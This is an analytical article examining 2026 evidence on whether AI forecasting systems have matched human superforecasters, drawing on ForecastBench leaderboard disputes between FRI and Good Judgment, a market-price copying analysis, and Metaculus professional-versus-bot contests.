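FRI described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected to "bullish" because many of those who gave an early date also said that the result wouldn't mean much. These forecasters cited the age of the human score, the lack of shared questions, and the many questions about weather, sports or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. One respondent thought the score showed how well language models predict in general, compared with the public and generalists, and was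 not meant as a specific comparison with superforecasters.

Another respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of finishing ahead through luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would finish ahead would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would be lower, since systems that answer the same questions tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a single system finishing narrowly ahead of the superforecasters would be weak evidence that language models had matched them.

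Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this reading, which is also a little unfair to FRI, since FRI noted in its short summary that people debate the milestone's significance. The two accounts are compatible. Superforecasters expected AI to pass their score sooner than the other groups did, and some expected this partly because they thought the test favored AI.

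## Leaderboard results since May 2026 and the dispute over them

In April 2026 superforecasters led on both of ForecastBench's question types. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At the end of June (June 29, according to Dominus), a system from the company Cassi became the first AI system to pass them on market questions. In August Cassi's system led superforecasters 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index.

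The system is listed in the data as Cassi-2026-05-10. May 10 fits FRI's two-week timetable, and June 29 is 50 days later, so the entry seems to have taken the lead on the first day it was eligible for the leaderboard, beating the superforecasters with forecasts made seven weeks earlier.

Superforecasters stayed first overall. On July 6 they scored 69.3, according to Lightning Rod (2026), a company that builds forecasting models, whose own entry was fourth with 67.7. Four days earlier, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better in everything else.

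FRI responded on July 16 by reporting that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The table it posted that day, which appears in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), still listed the superforecaster median first. FRI based its claim on a statistical test of whether the leading systems could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All were above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy.

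FRI added that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also reported that 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, up from one shortly before. The top three came from the company Torchcast. FRI considers these early rankings fairly stable, but three of the four DeepMind models that were ahead in March had fallen back by mid-April, so some of the 17 probably did too.

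By about mid-September the overall gap had almost closed. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, published in October but apparently written a month earlier, gives 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI system. Both figures are below the superforecasters' 69.3 in July, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone got worse, because the index drifts as questions resolve.

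### Why statistical parity is weaker than a crossing

FRI's October 2025 projection gave the date when the models' trend line would reach the superforecasters' score. Its July claim that a system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters is weaker, because it requires only that the test fail to reject equal accuracy. That can happen because the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate or because there are too few results to detect a difference.

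The July 6 standings suggest how large a difference could go undetected. Lightning Rod's entry trailed the superforecasters by 1.6 index points, roughly 0.010 on the Brier scale, and the company counted it among the systems inside the superforecasters' confidence interval. That gap is half the size of the one in October 2025. At the fitted rate of 0.016 a year, models would need more than seven months to close it, so a system could reach statistical parity more than half a year before its score matches the superforecasters' score.

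Much of the noise probably comes from the superforecasters' score, half of which is based on 57 resolved market questions. AI systems make new forecasts every two weeks, but these can't make that score any more certain.

The p-values also differ between systems. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would finish at least this far ahead 41% of the time. A value of 0.5 would mean identical scores, so Cassi's system had nearly matched their score. The xAI and DeepMind entries, with p-values around 0.15, were about one standard error behind. They may well have been slightly worse than the superforecasters, though FRI could not show it.

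Cassi's system scored slightly better than the superforecasters on market questions. By Dominus's figures, it beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220, and the superforecasters beat the market's by 0.0173. Based on the published intervals, the difference of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012. Even if the two were equally good, Cassi would lead by at least this much about 35% of the time.

### Projected and observed dates

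The projected dates below are those of Bastani and colleagues from October 2025.

| Questions | Projected parity date | 95% interval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 | An AI system passed superforecasters on June 29, 2026 |
| All | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | FRI reported statistical parity on July 16, 2026; superforecasters still 0.1 index points ahead around mid-September |

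All three results fall inside their intervals, though the market interval was so wide that almost any date would have fallen inside it. The dataset result came a month earlier than projected, and the market result more than three months later. If the horizontal axis of FRI's chart is the release date, the forecasts of May 10 are the better comparison for market questions, and the delay is only about two months. AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on each question type by the end of June, but none had passed them overall by about mid-September. The October projections had also implied that the overall score would lag behind both parts.

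Bastani and colleagues fitted their October trend line to models given simple prompts and no news. Cassi's system uses search and several models, and the company had refined it since January, mainly by improving how it gathers and organizes information. The Tournament rules allow all of this, so Cassi's result is a fair test of when any AI system would catch up with superforecasters, though a less good test of whether the models themselves improved at the projected rate.

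Alexander gives two estimates of how much such systems add. In July he cited a Metaculus finding that they added the equivalent of nine months of progress in the underlying models, and noted that several people in the field thought this too low. By November he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Adding six to nine months to July 2026 gives January to April 2027 for a model without special tooling, which is later than FRI's central date but well inside its interval. FRI's simplest runs might take longer still, since even Metaculus's basic bots can search the web.

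FRI's July report omits the best score from its own runs with simple prompts, which would directly test the October projection. Harford writes that models with no special tuning score just over 61, below the general public's 62.8. His figure for the models probably comes from the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see market prices. GPT-4.5's October 2025 score was equivalent to about 68 on the index, and drift in the scale since then explains only a small part of the difference between that score and Harford's figure.

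### Good Judgment's reply

On July 24 Good Judgment responded to FRI's report with *Not So Fast*, which accuses FRI of making a "clickbait claim" on X and leaving the caveats for later in the thread. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome. It says that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its client work, but gives no figures and admits that the sample is small.

Its main complaint is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score fixed in July 2024. FRI had already conceded that the comparison gets less reliable with time. But even a perfect adjustment for question difficulty would not fully answer the complaint, because superforecasters may have improved too. Bastani and colleagues had raised that possibility in October 2025, and thought language models might be one reason for it.

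Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers a little evidence on how good superforecasters are now. It compares their forecasts for 16 races with Polymarket's prices on the day before the election. The count in Alaska was unfinished. If the Democrat won there, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101; if the Republican won, the scores were 0.108 and 0.130. The lead of 0.015 in the first case is close to the 0.0173 by which the 2024 panel beat its market prices. This suggests that the old human score isn't badly out of date, but 16 races decided on one night tend to go the same way, and Good Judgment did not include an AI system.

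Good Judgment also repeats its objection that the 2024 forecasters did not work as a team. It now cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research program that produced the first superforecasters, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Nobody knows how much better an established team would have scored on ForecastBench.

The company's criticism of the questions is stronger. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that sports databases and climate records can largely answer these, unlike the novel geopolitical questions its clients ask. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the superforecasters' market questions came from the same kinds of site. But FRI had called Cassi's lead significant because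 market questions often require judgment about one-off events, and that argument is weaker if many of them don't.

ForecastBench also leaves out some kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote in November, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

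Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the new leaders may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5 led on market questions in October 2025 by repeating the prices in its prompt, and FRI did not discuss in its July report whether the new leaders do the same. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanation for April 2026 was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of that cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90%.

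The test is suggestive but small. The Federal Reserve schedules eight rate decisions a year, so a test running from November 2024 to mid-2026 covers about 14. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens, but a 100% forecast receives a penalty of a full point if it doesn't.

### 527 entries against the market price

Dominus looked at price copying across the whole benchmark in August, testing whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions was more or less accurate than the market price. 442 entries were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

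A few of 527 entries will beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at 5%. To pass on its own, an entry would need a p-value of about 0.0001 (0.05 ÷ 527) or lower. Cassi's system came closest with 0.004, followed by the superforecasters with 0.017 and the next best entry with 0.035.

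Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been in the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it was leading on largely the same questions. The leader among hundreds of entries has usually benefited from luck as well as skill, so the true margin of Cassi's system over the market is probably smaller than 0.0220.

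Dominus describes the result as a comparison with the price each entry "was handed", but the test uses the due-date price, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompts. The description therefore makes the entries look slightly worse than they are. In a separate count of 273 leaderboard entries, 239 would have scored at least as well by submitting the due-date price unchanged, and 204 by submitting the older price.

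Cassi's system probably does more than copy the market price, since copying wouldn't put it ahead of the market. Other leading entries' forecasts are closer to the price. An anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts, and several more in the top 30 were that close on over 40%. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying. About half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster will give a forecast near the market price.

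### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest that needs no adjustment for difficulty, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 season, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chooses the professionals based on their forecasting record on the site. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

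Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones doesn't help them get chosen. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The bots' average score in the second quarter of 2025 was about −20. They would get that score on one question if they gave a 41% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 50%.

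| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Wilson (2026) reported the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The approximate interval in the table is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. The professionals could still be ahead by several points, but a lead like the one they had in 2025 is very unlikely. In July, Good Judgment said these contests showed that professionals beat language models "by a large margin." That was true of the results up to 2025 but not of the spring results, which Metaculus published in September.

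In the summer ranking of individual forecasters, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots it includes, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

This is better evidence of parity than FRI's July report because it does not rely on old human forecasts or a chain of intermediate models. It also compares a group of bots with a group of people, which some critics of the October projection had asked for. But the professionals are not the panel that FRI surveyed, and the questions all resolve within a few months, so the contest does not test longer-range forecasts.

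The Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to people and bots, has produced similar results. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander says a Cup has about 50 questions, so luck can greatly affect the rankings.

### The new superforecaster round

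FRI promised a new superforecaster survey for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and a new type of question answered with a range of values. Harford wrote that FRI was gathering more human forecasts. No results from the survey seem to have appeared by early December, and in November Alexander still cited the July report as his evidence for parity on ForecastBench. The wait is not surprising, because FRI normally requires 50 days of results, which it would have only in late November or December if superforecasters answered in October.

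The new survey should allow a direct comparison on shared questions, as in July 2024. Good Judgment expects it to "merely reset the clock", because the human score will immediately start to go out of date again. The company would prefer a continuous public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

A new human score may also measure something different from the old one. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If FRI lets them do so in the survey, AI systems will be compared with people who have help from AI.
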